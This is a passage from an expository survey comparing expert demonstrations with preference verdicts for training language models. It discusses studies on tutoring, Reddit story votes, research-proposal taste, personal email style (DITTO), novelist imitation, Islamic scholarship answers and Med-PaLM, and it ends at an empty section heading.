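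Not all of these failures came from failing to learn from experts. The researchers had told LearnLM to teach by asking questions, so some of its persistence came from following instructions. One tutor liked to greet pupils they had helped before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so training on greetings would not tell it whom to greet. Still, each edit pairs the model's draft with an expert's improved version for a real pupil. Such pairs, collected over thousands of lessons, could teach a model about pacing in a way that a few polished dialogues can't, because they show where its own judgment goes wrong.

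Training on results alone would avoid the need for demonstrations or comparative feedback. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutors trained by rewarding how much a simulated student learned. The largest did better than human teachers on a set of maths tutoring dialogues, according to a model trained to score teaching. But the reward gave the tutors no incentive to encourage anyone or build rapport, because the student was another language model, which doesn't get discouraged.

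## Editors, reviewers and voters: the part of a verdict that criteria miss

An editor who accepts a story and a reader who votes for a joke judge other people's writing without writing anything to show a learner how to do better. If only an expert's own work could convey unstated norms, a model trained on such verdicts should learn nothing beyond what a good list of criteria covers. Spangher and colleagues provide a test of this with 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

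The study used records of what people had already decided rather than asking anyone for new ratings. The records include whether a conference accepted a paper, which articles a newspaper put on its homepage and how many votes a joke received. They cover 317 million judgments, but only about 16 million are individual decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals, such as the likes on a tweet. The study turned these records into 42 tasks in which a model predicts which texts people favoured, and its main comparisons use 28 of them.

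### Checks, criteria and a model trained on verdicts

Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors. The simplest relies on checks that a program can run, such as whether a proposed software change makes failing tests pass.

The next predictor adds written criteria that a language model applies to each text, such as whether a software author's message explains what changed and why, or whether a short story's rhythm holds when read aloud. Most of the criteria came from automated searches. In one method, a language model reads texts with their verdicts and proposes criteria that would explain the verdicts, much as GPT-4o wrote its guide from the maths teachers' replies. The searches also drew on more than 53,000 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

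The third predictor, the full model, is a small language model trained on the texts and verdicts. Its input usually includes the criteria scores as well, so it can use all the information available to the second predictor.

A predictor's AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that it ranks a random text that people favoured above a random one that they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus the AUC of the predictor limited to checks and criteria.

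### Votes for short stories

On WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit, people write stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792, a gap of 0.127. Subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would achieve gives the share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured:

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

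Some of the other 43% comes from cues that don't make a story better, because a model trained on verdicts will use anything that correlates with votes. Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such cues for this task, including the number of blank lines and short paragraphs. Removing the part of the full model's score that these cues could predict lowered its AUC to 0.737, and the criteria's 0.165 is then about 70% of what remains. When they instead gave the cues to the criteria predictor, the full model still added 0.099, about a third of the original 0.292. So for stories, roughly 30% of the predictable preference remains unexplained after either correction.

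Most other tasks did less well under the same correction:

| Verdict | Cues removed | Full model before | Full model after | Still ahead of the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for stories | 70 | 0.792 | 0.737 | Yes |
| Citations of papers | 57 | 0.884 | 0.773 | Yes |
| Acceptance of papers | 43 | 0.777 | 0.654 | No |
| Votes for jokes | 58 | 0.747 | 0.641 | No |
| Media pickup of press releases | 23 | 0.774 | 0.729 | No |

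The full model stayed ahead in only three of 13 tasks, and one of those, on whether a US agency agreed with a public comment, was practically a tie (0.568 against 0.563). For paper acceptance, the cues alone, which included unidiomatic English and a link to public code in the abstract, predicted the verdict better than the criteria did.

Spangher and colleagues consider the ten negative results uninformative because the correction is deliberately harsh. If longer stories also tend to be better, removing the effect of length removes some of the quality too. When the researchers shuffled the cues so that they carried no information, the same procedure still produced 42–73% of the drop in three tasks, though at most 26% in the other ten. This defence of the method is fair, but it leaves the claim that gaps exist in every field much less secure than the results for stories and citations.

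### Whose verdicts are hardest to put into words

Before this harsher correction, the criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The results varied more between individual tasks than between fields. Across coding tasks, for example, the criteria missed between 8% and 28%.

Humour was easier to put into words than Spangher and colleagues expected. Criteria captured about 85% of the predictable votes for jokes, and one of the strongest criteria was how likely a joke was to spread. But a person would struggle to apply that criterion, and the language model could probably do so only because it had read so much of the internet. A written criterion may therefore still depend on the unstated judgment of whoever applies it, as the maths mark scheme did. The articulability gap doesn't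 measure this judgment, because anything the language model adds when it applies the criteria is counted as captured by the words.

Written criteria captured less of the predictable preference in crowd verdicts than in expert selections. The difference was small for academic papers, where the criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. It was large for fiction, where the criteria missed none of the predictable preference in expert lists of the best stories. Across the 28 tasks, the criteria also tended to miss more when more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46.

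Spangher and colleagues connect this to what Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group rather than to any one member. Another possibility is that experts who award prizes often have to explain their choices to one another, which would favour reasons they can state.

In either case, the pattern makes the study less relevant to professional norms than its size suggests. Readers who vote for stories on Reddit aren't holding one another to the standards of a profession. Researchers who cite a paper come closer to doing so, but citations partly measure attention, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge. The citation result is still the best evidence here about professionals, because it held after the correction.

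### When the two predictors disagree

A gap in AUC doesn't show how often a learner relying on criteria would make the wrong choice. Spangher and colleagues therefore looked at groups of texts from which people had picked some and passed over others, such as the answers to one question on a maths forum. They identified the text each predictor ranked highest in every group. In 13 of the 16 tasks where this was possible, the full model's top-ranked text matched a human choice more often than the criteria-based predictor's did.

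The full model outperformed the criteria most on citations, where its overall success rate was 17 percentage points higher. When the two predictors disagreed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria on citations, 2.1 times as often on paper acceptance, and 1.5 times as often on stories.

### Could better criteria close the gap?

The searches may have missed the right criteria. When Spangher and colleagues increased the number of criteria for stories from 8 to 144, the AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.665 and was levelling off towards 0.668. To estimate how much they had missed, they used a method from ecology for counting unseen species. If nearly every criterion found in a new search has turned up before, there are probably few left to find.

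They also estimated that better wording of the criteria would add at most 0.05 on any task, and that a better language model to apply them would add at most 0.031. More elaborate ways of combining the criteria made no difference. Both limits are well below the original gap of 0.127 for stories, but the corrected gap is only about 0.07, which leaves little margin for error.

On the five tasks with enough recent texts to check, the gap was about the same for texts written after the full model's original training ended. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from the model having seen popular texts during that training. Separate lists of criteria for each subfield didn't close the gap either, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by pooling communities that want opposite things, as fans of dark comedy and slapstick do.

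Two people then read 50 texts per task that the full model rated highly but the criteria did not, and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist near the end or a new idea. These qualities are easy to put into words, but no attempt to name what was missing closed more than 0.025 of the gap.

Novelty may be a special case. A language model given one story and the instruction "reward originality" can't detect whether the forum has had forty similar stories that month. The full model was trained on thousands of the forum's stories, so it may be able to. If that explains part of the gap, people could state the norm, but the learner needed wide reading in the field to apply it. An editor's sense of what is stale presumably also comes from wide reading.

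No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. The gap is whatever the study's criteria failed to predict, so it could include something an experienced editor would have quickly written down. The chick sexers' bump was also something an expert could write down. Spangher and colleagues have records of individual raters only for peer review, so they mostly can't separate a shared standard from differences between the people judging. For these reasons, they call it a gap rather than tacit knowledge.

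### Verdicts without a model answer

Whatever the gap consists of, the full model learned it from verdicts. This undermines a common reason for the strong claim for demonstrations, which is that experts have to show whatever they can't say. For stories and citations, they could also convey some of what they can't say by choosing. Some other norm might still be teachable only through demonstrations, but a defender of the strong claim has to say which one and why.

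Skilled people had written much of what the voters and reviewers were judging, an advantage that many sets of comparisons lack. A gripping story can win votes only if someone has written it. For the accountant's junior, this would be like watching the partner choose between letters by other qualified accountants, many of which offer a phone call, something the junior's own drafts almost never do.

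The winning texts were therefore demonstrations too, although nobody wrote them for the model. Spangher and colleagues didn't train a model on the winners alone, so their results can't show how much their model learned from good writing and how much from seeing what lost. It would be fairly easy to train a model only on the stories that readers liked and then test how often it picks the winner from new pairs. If it did as well as the model trained on both winners and losers, the losing stories would have added nothing.

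The full model also only ranks texts. To test it on machine-written drafts, Spangher and colleagues had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added the human responses, and ranked them all with both predictors. The criteria gave higher ranks to stories with rising tension, a payoff and plenty of dialogue, while the full model gave higher ranks to those with rhythm, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. On average, the full model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top choice was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. This suggests that training a writer to satisfy the criteria would lose more of the unstated preference than training one to satisfy the full model would lose of the criteria. But no readers judged these stories, and nobody trained a writer with either predictor.

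Spangher and colleagues prefer records of real decisions, apprenticeship and correction by a community to a return to pairwise comparisons, because people who know they are being watched tend to report the preferences they can put into words. If they are right, the partner who fills in a form comparing two letters may fall back on a mental checklist, and would reveal more by deciding which letter to send. The study didn't test this, because it used no judgments that people had been asked to make.

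### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

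In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers who rated the same proposals agreed in their preferences 53% of the time before discussion, about what chance would produce. Afterwards, overall agreement was no higher, at 49%. For judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, although only 65 comparisons fell into that group after discussion.

Spangher and colleagues cite a more encouraging case. Food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work, rather than adding more rules, reduced the disagreement.

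Baig and colleagues built the benchmark only from pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, the most of any model tested. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none of them was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

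Part of the problem was that when both proposals answered the same question, models often focused on how well each one answered it. Both the models and the researchers had instructions in the rubric not to do this. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it had picked up some of the researchers' judgment.

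Baig and colleagues also showed models examples of the researchers' preferences alongside the rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% to 54%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. GPT-4o may also have learned individuals' habits when it had only two or three of the maths teachers' replies.

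This result is weak evidence against comparisons, because the models only read the examples, whereas the full model for stories trained on a large set of verdicts. The researchers also judged hastily, with 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE* that neither the people nor the models had enough to work with to form a considered opinion.

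Models are trained on far more finished research than any person has read, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests what they can do with it. The benchmark gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with the papers those communities published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from a model rated the proposals below the real papers, with the largest gap on chances of success, and proposals with no human counterpart did worst.

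Finished papers are demonstrations that leave out most of the decisions behind them, just as the partner's letter leaves out the check on the amount due. That may be why models still lack some judgment after reading so many papers. The missing judgment varies by field, though. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

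## Personal writing style: a few samples against hundreds of comparisons

The readers who voted on short stories hadn't written them, and the maths teachers who rewrote novices' replies didn't also choose between pairs of replies. To compare demonstrations and choices directly in writing, one person needs to supply both. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports a small test of this kind. One person wrote four emails and also made hundreds of choices between a model's drafts, and the four emails produced the better imitation of that person's style.

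The aim was to teach a model how one individual writes. Demonstrations suit this better than they suit teaching a professional norm, because there is no need to separate the person's habits from the norm. Someone who wants a model to write exactly as the accountancy partner does also wants it to copy the partner's fondness for the telephone.

### How DITTO turns samples into comparisons

Most people could offer a model only a handful of samples of their writing. SFT on so few texts tends to overfit, which means that the model memorises the texts instead of learning what they have in common. Shaikh and colleagues' method, DITTO, gets more out of each sample by pairing it with the model's own attempts at the same task:

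1. Train the model briefly on the person's samples with SFT, stopping before it memorises them. The result serves as the reference model from then on.
2. Have the model write ten drafts for each sample's prompt.
3. Build pairs from the samples and drafts. In 70% of the pairs, the person's text beats one of the newest drafts. In 20%, it beats a draft from an earlier round. In the remaining 10%, a later draft beats an earlier one.
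4. Train the model on these pairs for a few steps with DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

With seven samples and four rounds, the model writes 280 drafts. Nobody has to read them, because the method assumes that the person's own text is always better. This is a fairly safe assumption for style, since nobody matches a person's style better than that person. The method also ranks later drafts above earlier ones, which is riskier because Shaikh and colleagues can't guarantee that the model improves in every round, although it usually did. They include these comparisons because training that only favoured the seven samples would make all other text less likely, and the model could overfit again.

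DITTO therefore trains on comparisons, but the person supplies only demonstrations. Unlike SFT, DPO makes the model's own drafts less likely as well as making the person's email more likely. If every draft opens with "I hope this email finds you well" and the person never writes that, training makes the phrase less likely.

DITTO works better when the model writes new drafts in every round. When the model wrote all its drafts at the start instead, DITTO's win rate against other versions of the method fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

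### Students, journalists and volunteers

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on 20 authors. Ten were students who had written emails and blog posts on controversial topics, and ten were writers of news articles. For each author, they trained a separate model on seven writing samples. They then gave GPT-4 a text the author had written and outputs from two methods, and had it pick the output closer to the author's text.

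They also recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models. Each person named four email-writing tasks and wrote two emails for each of two tasks, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they liked. They typically changed nearly half of the draft. One replaced a polished recommendation of the film *Inception* with an excited admission of having watched *Tenet* three times without understanding it. Participants then chose blind between emails generated by the different methods for the other two tasks.

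| Win rate against the other methods | News articles | Student writing | Volunteers' emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 82.5% | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same samples | 73.9% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 53.7% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the person's own instructions | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 19.4% | 31.9% | 27.3% |

DITTO and SFT both started from Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4. The volunteers made 320 choices, and each method appeared in 128 of them. DITTO won 88 and SFT won 71. SFT's results also varied more, with win rates for individual students ranging from 18% to 86%, compared with 58% to 82% for DITTO. But on the students' writing, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with samples was not statistically significant.

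The volunteers' own instructions test how much of their style they could put into words. A model prompted with those instructions won 60 choices, and the same model given four sample emails won 66. The difference is small, so the study gives little reason to think that the samples contained much that the volunteers couldn't describe. Training alone didn't make a large difference either, since SFT won 71. Only DITTO, with 88, was far ahead. Even with samples in its prompt, GPT-4 used words like "greatly" and "appreciate" far more than DITTO did.

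*PERSA* (2026), a more recent study, trained models to give feedback on programming in one professor's style, and most of the improvement came from SFT. SFT raised the share of feedback that matched the professor's style from 14% to 82%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 96%. The final model scored 95.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of phrases shared with the reference feedback, so the professor's style was probably quite formulaic.

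*GRAVITY* (2025) is evidence that contrast helps. It used profiles of users' interests, values and personalities to generate synthetic preferences between pairs of options, then trained one model with SFT on the chosen options and another with DPO on both the chosen and rejected ones. The DPO model captured fine-grained preferences better. However, no real person made the choices, and GPT-4o judged the results.

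### Four emails against 500 choices

DITTO and SFT learned from the same demonstrations, so DITTO's win over SFT can't show whether demonstrations work better than comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues tested that separately, with one of them playing the user.

This person wrote two emails inviting lab mates out for ice cream and two telling students that there would be no seminar. The seminar emails are short and friendly. The invitations are sillier, with "EYE SCREAM" in one and "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone" at the end of the other. The same person also chose the better draft in each of 500 pairs. Shaikh and colleagues trained models with DPO on increasing numbers of these pairs and compared their outputs with those of a DITTO model trained on the four emails.

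The results depended on which model wrote the drafts. When the original Mistral model wrote them, even 500 choices brought no improvement relative to DITTO. When the drafts came from a model that had already gone through SFT on the four emails, the choices did help, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO.

Coverage explains the difference, because the person can only choose between emails the model writes. A model trained to be a polite assistant will hardly ever write "EYE SCREAM" unprompted. The person could pick the less stiff of two stiff emails 500 times, and the DPO loss would still contain no term for a joke that appeared in neither email. The phone call had the same problem, since it appeared in only one draft out of 1,000. After SFT on the four emails, the drafts were more likely to include jokes, good and bad, and the person's choices could then help the model tell them apart.

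*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons, are guaranteed to reach the best model only if the comparisons cover the possible responses broadly. Reinforcement learning that keeps drawing new responses from the model can work with partial coverage.

In the email test, the person judged drafts from a model that stayed the same throughout, whereas DITTO kept producing new drafts as its model improved. Some of DITTO's advantage may therefore have come from the fresh drafts rather than the emails. The test had no condition in which the person labelled 50 pairs, waited while the model trained on them, and then labelled 50 new ones. If the person had chosen the looser email each time, the drafts might have become a little looser in every round until one of them made a joke. The test shows that choosing between a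 polite assistant's drafts is a poor way to teach it to be silly, but not that it could never work.

The result is much stronger evidence for the weak claim, that teaching by demonstration takes less time than teaching by comparison. If an email takes five minutes to write and a choice takes twenty seconds, four emails take as long as 60 choices, and 500 choices take nearly three hours.

Still, the test involved only one person, who had helped design the method and knew what the test was for. Shaikh and colleagues call the test preliminary, and each win rate rests on only 20 pairs of outputs. An even split would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%. They also tried only one model, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. A newer model might start joking at the first hint of informality, which would make comparisons much more useful.

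Training with DITTO can also weaken a model's other skills, which the person comparing outputs or writing samples wouldn't notice. One model solved 13% of a set of programming problems after the training, down from 31%, and models trained this way sometimes replied, "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the added training for unrelated tasks restored the original score.

### Can a model judge style?

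The test on 20 authors relied on GPT-4 to recognise a person's style. Shaikh and colleagues checked that it could by giving it texts by two students on the same topic, and it picked the right author 82% of the time.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) gives a reason to be more cautious. The study prompted a model to write like each of 50 bloggers and measured the results in three ways, one of which simply compared features such as punctuation and common words. The main measure was a program trained to recognise whether two texts share an author. It gave pairs of posts an average similarity of 0.756 when they were by the same blogger and 0.626 when they were by different bloggers. The model's imitations scored only about 0.5 against the blogger they imitated, so they were less like that blogger's posts than another blogger's posts were on average.

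For another measure, a language model listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked new texts for them. It found 54% of the traits in imitations written from a model-made style profile, compared with 43% in the bloggers' own posts. Across 1,000 imitations, the program's scores and the language model's were almost uncorrelated.

GPT-4's task was easier in the DITTO benchmark, because it compared two outputs with a real text instead of working from a list. But given Sawant's result, the volunteers' choices are better evidence that DITTO works than GPT-4's judgments are, even though there were only 16 volunteers. Sawant also suspects that closing the gap will take training rather than better prompts. That fits DITTO's results, but Sawant's study didn't test any trained models.

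### Novelists' complete works

A style can be easy to recognise without being good. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked readers about both style and quality. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, and had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, working from 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage's content.

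GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using everything by that author they could buy. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to write each excerpt from its description. They kept the passage that everyone would later have to imitate out of the training data.

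The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages, one human and one machine, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and, with the author's original in front of them, the one closer to it in style. The writers never judged their own work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. They divide the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's. If readers choose the machine's passage with probability $p$, the ratio is

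$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that the machine's passage won about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine.

| Odds ratio (and share of choices for the machine) | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompting: quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuning: style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
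| Fine-tuning: quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Prompting and fine-tuning both used demonstrations, and nobody trained a model on comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether comparisons would have worked. Twenty excerpts were enough for trained writers to produce a better imitation than the prompted models could, so the excerpts contained a good deal that those models failed to extract.

Fine-tuning also used 583 times as much text on average. The amount varied widely between authors (Tony Tulathimutte had published two books, while Haruki Murakami's model trained on 22), but across the 30 authors it had almost no connection with readers' preferences for the fine-tuned models. Part of the gain may not have come from the demonstrations, because Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on an author's books can make a model recall text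 it memorised in its original training.

### Recognisable style and good writing

Trained writers were much surer that the fine-tuned passages sounded like the author than that they were well written. The 58% for quality could plausibly be anything from 52% to 63%. The writers' judgments of style and quality had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted passages, but only 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that signs of machine writing had hurt both style and quality, and that without those signs readers could judge the two separately.

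Clichés were one such sign. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and trained writers' preferences, and afterwards for almost none of it. So some of what looks like craft is avoiding bad habits. Comparisons could probably teach a model to avoid them too, since its drafts differ in how many clichés they contain and a reader can choose the one with fewer.

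The absence of clichés doesn't explain why the fine-tuned passages beat those of skilled human writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons readers gave for their choices in the same experiment. General readers tended to mention flow and clarity. Trained writers gave longer explanations and discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and whether the passage had earned its tone. One admired the repetition in a fine-tuned imitation of Robinson ("The wind was dying, the sun was sinking") and thought the human version had trouble finding its rhythm.

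Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that effects like Robinson's come from sentence-by-sentence judgment that nobody could specify in a prompt. The trained writers could describe these effects once they had the passage in front of them, much as the chick sexer could point to the right spot on a picture. But explaining why a sentence works is different from giving instructions that would produce it, and the books supplied thousands of sentences that worked.

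But the writers' choices may not have reflected their own standards. In interviews afterwards, one worried that they had looked mainly for readability and picked "the easier as opposed to the more unique" passage. If others did the same, the comparisons measured something closer to polish than to originality. The fine-tuned passages had an advantage in polish because GPT-4o had corrected their grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips. The study also used only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author, and compared each with three human passages.

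The outline made the task easier for everyone. In the Robinson passage, it already specified that the narrator would imagine a statue of a woman in the woods and mention Lot's wife. The models learned to phrase a passage as Robinson might, without having to decide what should go into it. The accountant's junior would be in a similar position if someone told him to put the amount first, offer a phone call and leave out the apology, and then judged him on the phrasing.

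## Religious scholars and physicians: model answers written by professionals

A scholar or physician who answers a question from the public has to decide what to include as well as how to phrase it. Someone who writes in about chest pain may need to be asked how long it has lasted, warned how uncertain the advice is, or told to go to hospital. Developers have paid experts in both professions to write model answers, and the religious scholars also supplied preference pairs.

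### How seven scholars made the data

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wanted a language model to answer questions in keeping with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven experts worked on the data in three teams for about a year. The senior scholars who led the teams drew up a framework and refined it during the work. Under this framework, answers should separate facts from value judgments and state whether all scholars, most of them or only a few support a position. If a question assumes a particular idea of harm or autonomy, the answer may point this out and reframe the question. The scholars also recognized in the framework that Islamic sources leave some choices open.

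The experts typed questions into a platform that showed answers from three models side by side. They labelled each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable, and kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. Sometimes they started from a distinction they cared about, such as the one between consensus and legitimate disagreement, and wrote a question to test whether the models' answers would reflect it.

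For each question they kept, the experts wrote an answer from scratch, revised a model's answer or adapted outside material. This produced 2,782 curated answers to 2,546 questions. The experts took 543 of the answers (19.5%) word for word from a model, so they selected about a fifth of the "demonstrations" rather than writing them. One team did most of this copying. A language model then tidied the grammar and translated the answers, so each exists in both Arabic and English.

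The labels also yielded 5,386 preference pairs with almost no extra work. Each pair combines an answer the experts accepted with one they had called unacceptable. An expert wrote the accepted answer in 4,899 of the pairs (91%), and a model wrote it in the rest.

### Adding the answers, then the pairs

Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model from Google's Gemma 3 family, each with SFT on about 2.9 million examples and then DPO on about 195,000 preference pairs. The baseline used only general-purpose data. The second version added the scholars' answers to the SFT data, where they made up about one in a thousand examples. The third included those answers and also added the scholars' preference pairs to the DPO data, where they made up about 3% of the pairs.

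Each team leader then wrote 50 new questions, and all three leaders judged the models' answers to all 150 without knowing which model had written each answer. They could prefer one answer, call a tie or fail both.

| Comparison | First model preferred | Second model preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against answers and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
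| Answers against answers and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The model trained on the answers beat the baseline 78% of the time, excluding ties and double failures. A model also trained on the pairs beat the answers-only model 57% of the time, but that difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.17$).

The answers probably helped, because each of the three leaders separately preferred the trained model to the baseline. The benefit doesn't seem to come from new facts. On a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, the baseline scored 74.2% and both trained models scored 74.0%, which suggests that they had learned to use what they already knew differently.

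Length complicates this comparison because longer answers were more likely to win, and the trained models' answers averaged about 340 words to the baseline's 152. The framework calls for context and reasoning, so some of the extra length may come from following the norm. Sencar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a separate preference for long answers.

The benefit also varied a lot between sets of questions. The model trained on answers won 80.0% of judgments on the first team's questions and the baseline won 6.7%. On the second team's questions, they won 33.3% and 20.7%. The first team had supplied almost no copied answers, while the second had copied 47% of its answers from models, so expert writing may teach more. However, the teams covered different subjects, and the trained model won only 40.7% of judgments on the third team's questions, even though that team had copied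 only 9.5% of its answers.

### Why the pairs may have been better than they looked

Nobody trained a model on the scholars' pairs without their answers. The model had already gone through SFT on largely the same accepted answers before it was trained on the pairs, so the pairs could mainly add the contrast with the rejected answers. If the pairs had come first, the answers might have seemed to add little instead.

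The experiment couldn't have shown that choosing is enough, either, because experts wrote 91% of the chosen answers and any large gain could have come from their writing.

The rejected answers may also have been poor training data. Several models had written them over the course of a year, before training began. Shaikh and colleagues' method for imitating a person's style worked much better when the model being trained kept writing new drafts for comparison. After SFT on the scholars' answers, the model may no longer have made many of the mistakes that the pairs were meant to correct.

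Finally, the judges disagreed so often that a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Sencar and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two judges gave the same verdict on the same pair of answers. $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how common each verdict was overall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.14 across the whole test and 0.04 for the comparison that isolates the pairs. In that comparison, given the verdicts in the table, two judges would agree by chance 28% of the time, and a kappa of 0.04 means they actually agreed about 30% of the time. For the baseline against the answers, the same calculation gives 34% agreement by chance and 46% actual agreement.

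If the pairs produced the better answer in 57% of cases with a winner, a study would need about 300 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This study had fewer than 112, because the three judges reached a majority verdict on only 112 of the 150 questions, and some of those verdicts were that the answers tied or that both failed.

The three judges had also led the project. They didn't know which model wrote which answer, but they were testing whether a model had learned their own understanding of the framework. Even after a year of working together on that framework, they differed widely in their judgment of what counts as adequate. When they compared the baseline with the model trained on answers, one judge failed both answers 32% of the time, and the other two did so 5% and 6% of the time.

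### Forty answers from clinicians

Medicine has a longer record of this kind of training. One of the first well-known attempts was Med-PaLM, a Google model that Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) described in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. Its predecessor, Flan-PaLM, correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but its answers to ordinary people's health questions were often poor.

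In the preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), five clinicians wrote example answers to health questions, then threw out those they thought unsuitable for teaching a model, which left 40. The research team kept all of the model's 540 billion parameters fixed and used the examples to train only a short string of numbers that goes in front of every question. This is a much smaller change than ordinary SFT.

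Clinicians then rated answers to 140 new questions without knowing whether Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM or another clinician had written them. Five people with no medical training rated how helpful the answers were.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
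| Contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Were helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Forty answers can't contain much medical knowledge, so they probably showed the model what sort of answer a clinician gives, and the model supplied the facts itself. The results on incorrect content fit this, since Med-PaLM did slightly worse than its predecessor, though by only about four answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write in more detail, which leaves out less but creates more opportunities for mistakes. The scholars' answers also made a model's replies longer, and in both studies it's hard to tell whether the model got better at choosing what to include or just included more.

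Only one clinician judged each answer, which weakens the ratings. The study also had no version trained on clinicians' choices between Flan-PaLM's answers. Flan-PaLM produced answers in line with the consensus more than half the time, so clinicians would have had plenty of good ones to choose from. The change is therefore evidence for the weak claim, that a few demonstrations can be very efficient, but it provides little evidence about the strong one.

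### Right answers with and without wrong ones

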